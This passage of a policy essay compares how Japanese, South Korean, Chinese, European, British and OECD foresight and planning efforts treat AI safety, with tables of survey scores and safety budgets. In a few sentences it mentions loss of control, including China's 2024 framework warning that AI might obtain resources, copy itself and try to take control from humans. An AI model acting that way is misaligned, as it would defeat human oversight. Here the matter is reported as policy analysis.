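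A survey also can't show whether a rival is keeping a promise. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high enough compared with profits, firms would stop if and only if their rivals did. Poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the others to give up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for leading are high, this works only for some sizes of the gap between them. Shared foresight could help the two sides estimate that gap, but they would still need inspections or some other way to check compliance.

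Shared foresight might do more good by bringing rivals' estimates of the danger closer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A government may pause out of self-interest if it fears the catastrophe more than it values winning, but it has no such reason if it thinks the risk is close to zero. A joint study could at least show officials where they disagree. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races, report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that people's views of how AI might progress vary widely, and that running the game made them more aware of the uncertainty.

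Any such study would have to overcome the distrust that earlier documents created. Transformer reports that in 2026 the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. At a conference in Shanghai the previous summer, a Chinese participant had complained that the first line of the new American AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

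## Did the exercises deal with AI safety?

The large surveys dealt with AI safety only in part. Japanese experts have rated secure and reliable software highly since 2014, but the survey published in 2025 was the first to include a topic about AI surpassing people in general. South Korea asked about harmful effects in 2010–11, but the examples KISTEP reported had little to do with AI. China's 2017 AI Plan covered more kinds of risk than the surveys did, though briefly. Most of the detailed work on AI risk has come from regulators, safety institutes and special studies, which have little influence on research priorities.

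This section examines whether the exercises dealt with four safety concerns. Reliability means a system does its intended job without dangerous errors. Misuse means using AI to cause harm deliberately, as in a cyberattack. Social harm includes lost jobs and invasive surveillance, which can occur even when a system works as intended. Loss of human control means an AI system acts against people's intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

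| Document | Reliability | Misuse | Social harm | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2014 survey | Checking software in robots and cars | Software that is safe from remote attack | Agreement on living with machines | Only as new laws of robotics |
| Japan, 2019 survey | Theory of why deep learning works | Blocking intruders, disinformation | Agreement on living with machines | Only as new laws of robotics |
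| Japan, 2025 survey | AI that explains its judgements | Blocking intruders, disinformation | Agreement between people and AI | Measures for AI that surpasses humans |
| South Korea, 2010–11 survey (examples of harm) | None | A weapon that disables electronics | Recording of private lives | None |
| China, 2017 AI Plan | Testing and certification | Abuse of data, cyberattacks | Jobs, privacy | "Robot alienation", emergencies |

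### Safety topics in Japan

In the 2014 survey, one of the highest-rated information technology topics was a method of analysing the software in robots, self-driving cars and medical systems to confirm that it runs safely. NISTEP reports a score of 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 4, equivalent to 88 out of 100, which put the topic in the top tenth of the whole survey. Another topic, software without security holes that attackers could exploit remotely, scored 90. No topic that named AI scored above 83, so a ministry that followed the ratings had a better case for funding safe software than for funding AI.

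Experts expected robots to be doing most of the dangerous maintenance work by 2025, but the method for checking the robots' software to come into use only in 2030. If both forecasts had been right, people would have relied on the robots for about five years before they could check them properly. NISTEP asked about each topic separately, so respondents had no obvious place to say that one technology shouldn't be used until another was ready. Some did comment that safety costs extra, and that companies won't use even a working safety technology without an incentive.

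The survey had much less on loss of control. The closest topic was about society agreeing on new laws of robotics, as none covered AI surpassing human experts. That topic described machines contributing 40 per cent to the economy as a result of the agreement, so it presented rules for machines partly as a way to get more use out of them.

Yokoo and Koshiba report that many information technology topics in the 2014 survey needed ethical consideration. In 2019 NISTEP dropped the rating for ethical sensitivity and instead let respondents pick "ethical, legal and social issues" from a list of things policymakers should deal with. For the topic on agreement between people and machines, 62 per cent picked that option as necessary for the groundwork and 69 per cent for putting the agreement into practice. According to NISTEP, these were the highest shares in the information technology field. But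 none of the 11 topics under data science and AI was directly about safety. The closest was a theoretical explanation of why deep learning works, which could help engineers predict when a system will fail.

In the same survey, experts rated the importance of preventing the spread of disinformation at 79 out of 100, and that of producing text, images and sound that seem natural to people at about 69. Companies nevertheless developed the technology for producing such content first, which created the need for defences against disinformation.

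The 2025 survey had the widest range of safety topics. The table compares these with some topics on what AI could do, using the 100-point scores that Kishimoto and Tomizawa list.

| Safety topic | Score | Capability or use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing disinformation (two topics) | 85 and 79 | Creating jobs and halving working hours | 86 |
| Social agreement between people and AI | 79 | Helping to make government policy | 85 |
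| Measures for AI that surpasses humans | 78 | General-purpose AI that outperforms experts | 79 |
| AI that can explain its judgements | 76 | AI that forms and tests hypotheses | 72 |

The five safety topics average 79, the same as the survey's AI topics as a whole. The experts surveyed did not neglect safety, but their scores gave ministries no reason to put it ahead of other AI research. Respondents also gave almost the same score to building AI that outperforms human experts and to preparing for AI that surpasses humans. The average scores don't show whether respondents thought the two should go together or whether some wanted one and some the other.

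NISTEP's database puts these five topics in three different fields. Disinformation and social agreement are under information technology, explainable AI is under basic science, and the measures for AI that surpasses humans are under economy and society. This scattering makes safety harder to see, as it did for AI in general in earlier surveys.

Security against intruders ranked much higher, at fourth in the whole survey. Koiwai says it was the only leading topic that had also ranked highly in the 2021 follow-up. Experts did not need to imagine the harm, because people had been suffering from cyberattacks for decades.

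NISTEP's final report of March 2026 suggests deliberately using AI and robots that don't fully automate a task, so that people stay creative and curious as AI advances. It also calls for ways to measure the well-being of many "species", including AI and robots. Both ideas fit the report's picture of AI as a partner, but neither would help much with AI that causes harm.

The next step towards a budget, a Cabinet Office paper for the Seventh Basic Plan, leaves out even more about safety. It cites the Delphi survey as a help in identifying priority technologies, then makes four points about investing in them: following the latest research, combining disciplines, training people, and using national research institutes as a base. None is about risk. The paper also relies on CRDS, a research strategy centre at one of Japan's funding agencies. CRDS's latest AI report, *人工知能研究の新潮流 2025*, aims to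 raise AI's value to society and Japan's competitiveness.

Other Japanese bodies do study risk. For a report on managing the risks of AI (*生成AIをはじめとしたAIによる社会変容とリスクマネジメントに関する調査研究*), the Engineering Academy of Japan (EAJ, 2025) interviewed researchers, companies and lawmakers. The first of its four recommendations is for transparent and reliable AI. The academy worries about leaked data, electricity use and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. It is less convincing on loss of control. It says AI might choose actions people did not intend if it became conscious, but software can do that without being conscious, for example when its designers specify the goal badly.

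Japan's government set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. That September the institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, according to AISI (2025). It revised both in March 2025. Developers can use the guides straight away, unlike a survey topic, but the institute does not decide which research Japan funds.

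### South Korea's separate assessments

South Korea's fourth survey was its first to ask whether a technology might have harmful effects once the public used it widely. Choi and Choi give six examples that experts thought relatively likely to do so:

- underground storage of waste
- a "life log" that saves a person's life as sound and images
- gene therapy for fetuses
- a bomb whose electromagnetic pulse disables an enemy's electronics
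- genetically modified fish that produce useful substances
- a reactor process that turns uranium into plutonium

The life log comes closest to AI, because software that recognises faces and speech makes such a record much more revealing. The other worries are familiar ones about waste, genes and weapons. This is unsurprising, because AI hardly appeared on the survey's list and the experts could only warn about the technologies they were asked about.

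KISTEP wrote scenarios that described good and bad effects of the six technologies. But South Korea's main tool for studying harm is a separate annual technology assessment. Experts in the humanities, social science and technology work with members of the public to examine effects on the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment, then suggest how to increase the benefits and avoid the harm. Earlier subjects include big data in 2012 and 3D printing in 2013.

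Organisers use the foresight survey's list of technologies to help choose the subject of each assessment, and the findings go into research plans for that field and into the Basic Plan. On paper, this addresses the separation of priorities from risks better than the arrangements in any of the other countries. However, Choi and Choi both worked at KISTEP, and they don't give an example of a project that changed because of an assessment.

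South Korea assessed AI and gene editing in 2015, so it studied the social effects of AI a year before the AlphaGo match and the funding that followed. However, this was well before large language models. Because South Korea assesses only one or two subjects a year, a fast-moving technology can change completely before it is assessed again.

South Korea later opened a government AI safety institute, in November 2024. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, supports the industry and sets duties for "high-impact" uses and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Both followed the worldwide attention to AI risk after ChatGPT, and there is little sign that either began with a KISTEP survey.

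### What "controllable" means in China

The 2017 AI Plan is mainly a plan for growth, but it discusses risk several times. In DigiChina's translation, it states that China must "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It lists changes in employment, invasions of privacy and problems for law and international relations among the possible harms. By 2025 China was to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities".

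A later chapter is more detailed. It calls for a way to trace who is responsible when AI causes harm, safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, and tests that lead to safety certificates. It also calls for supervision of the whole process, from designing an algorithm to using it, and for officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

The clearest reference to loss of control is a promise to study "robot alienation" with other countries. The phrase is obscure, but it probably comes from Marxist usage, in which something people have made comes to dominate them. The plan also calls for solutions to emergencies in complex AI scenarios but does not define these emergencies.

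Chinese officials often use "secure and controllable" for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off or tamper with, so "controllable" is easily misread as a promise about runaway AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the plan uses the idea loosely, to cover accidents, foreign threats and political stability. The plan even presents as a benefit some of what other countries would call social harm. AI was to help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and maintain social stability.

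None of the five research directions the plan took from the CAE was about safety. But the plan did make the study of AI's economic and social effects part of the AI megaproject, which put some risk research inside a funded programme.

China then regulated AI one application at a time. Rules took effect for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for synthetic images and sound in January 2023, and for public generative AI services in August 2023. Many companies must pass a security assessment before launching a public generative AI service. Official guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, most of them about political content, discrimination, business ethics or personal rights. By the end of 2025 China had no general AI law, but these rules largely met the plan's more modest target of "initial" laws by that year.

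Concern about loss of control became much more explicit in September 2024, when a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI might one day obtain resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, so companies have more reason to worry about the binding rules on content.

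In October 2025 Chinese lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, with support for both basic research and risk monitoring. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 plan, published the same month, called for stronger AI governance and for better laws and ethical rules, immediately after calling for AI Plus to be carried out in full. As in 2017, promotion came first and safety was attached to it, but the party now had some working rules to build on.

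### Europe, Britain and the OECD

Foresight had little visible part in the EU AI Act, the most extensive attempt to regulate AI by risk. The European Commission relied on a group of 52 experts, who published ethics guidelines in 2019, and on a public consultation in 2020. It proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament's own technology assessment and foresight unit had studied AI, so some lawmakers may have known of that work.

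The original proposal for the EU's AI Act would have benefited from better foresight. It sorted AI systems by purpose, such as hiring staff or controlling a power grid, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier. National governments began to discuss the gap in late 2021, and the Parliament added detailed rules for foundation models in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the problem obvious. Under the final law, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of these risks.

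Britain's foresight body, the Government Office for Science, did study AI safety directly. It published *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, a few days before Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper set out five scenarios for 2030. In one, highly capable AI acts unpredictably. In others, AI disrupts employment, criminals misuse a wide range of tools, or the technology disappoints. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out a threat to humanity's existence from badly controlled AI. A companion paper from the science ministry described what current models could do and how they might cause harm.

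Together the two papers cover all four kinds of safety much better than the national surveys do. Scenarios suited the subject because officials could consider a disaster without first agreeing on its date or probability. But here too the money came before the foresight. In April 2023, six months before the papers appeared, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce on these models that became the AI Safety Institute. The papers may have helped persuade other governments at the summit, which commissioned a regular international scientific report on AI safety.

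The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, came closest to running a priority-setting exercise for AI safety. Its expert group on AI futures collected 38 possible risks, 21 benefits and dozens of policies, then had members rate them. NISTEP uses much the same method to rank technologies. The OECD report, published in November 2024, gives ten priorities of each kind. The risks include cyberattacks, manipulation, surveillance, accidents in critical systems, AI whose goals don't match people's intentions, and races in which developers spend too little on safety. But the OECD can't fund the research itself, and its member countries don't have to follow the advice.

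### How much money goes to safety?

Few governments publish a figure for AI safety research. The table compares four safety budgets with the closest available figure for promoting AI.

| Country | Safety | AI in general | Safety as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 205 million rupees for "safe and trusted AI" over five years | 104 billion rupees for the whole programme | 0.2% |
| United States | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024 | About $3 billion requested for non-defence AI research | 0.3% |
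| Canada | C$50 million for a safety institute over five years | C$2.4 billion package | 2% |
| Britain | About £66 million a year for its institute | About £500 million a year for the AI plan | 13% |

The shares are rough and leave out safety research that universities fund from ordinary grants. General AI budgets also include computing equipment, which is far more expensive than staff who test models. Even so, the gap between safety and general AI spending is very large everywhere except in Britain. For Japan, South Korea and China, it is harder to separate safety from other AI spending.

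Regular foresight doesn't explain the pattern well. Britain does regular foresight and spends the most on safety, but its taskforce grew out of ministers' concern about language models in early 2023. Political interest can also fade. In 2025 Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "Safety" from its institute's name.

High ratings haven't guaranteed money for safety either. Cybersecurity had the second-highest average score of the 12 information technology subfields in Japan's 2014 survey, while AI had the lowest. Yet Ryoichi Sasaki, who wrote up the cybersecurity results, complained that, as a share of the economy, Japan's government spent only a twelfth as much on security research as the United States did. He asked for long-term funding because attackers keep inventing new methods.

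### Is safety a job for regulators?

Many officials would say that foresight is the wrong place to look for safety work. Experts in a foresight survey identify what might be worth funding, and regulators later decide what people may sell or use. There is a good reason to keep the two jobs apart. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation. Experts who hope for funding may also be poor judges of their own field's dangers. In the 1980s, for example, the sharpest criticism of Strategic Computing came from computer scientists outside the programme.

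But this is an argument for independent regulators, and they can require a company to show that its model is safe only if someone knows how to show it. For loss of control in particular, researchers still lack reliable methods. Someone has to fund that research years before a regulator needs the results, and the purpose of foresight is to decide what to fund that far ahead. Companies fund some of it, but they have less reason to study harms that fall on other people.

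Separation also hides problems of timing. In Japan's 2019 forecasts, social agreement on living with machines was expected seven years after machines could converse naturally, but a ranking by importance gave ministers no reason to notice the gap. A risk assessor would probably have asked what should happen during those seven years.

Competition makes it more harmful to separate safety research from priority-setting. A government that fears falling behind will find it easier to cut or postpone safety research if another office funds it, and the race models suggest that developers take the fewest precautions when rivals are close. Including safety in the priority-setting exercise would at least make ministers choose openly between a faster technology and a safer one, though the pressure to compete would remain.

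Foresight bodies could do this without becoming regulators. South Korea already feeds the results of its assessments back into research plans. NISTEP could add one survey question asking which safety topics should be finished before a given technology comes into use. Experts in the 2014 survey in effect answered this question for maintenance robots, with dates five years apart.
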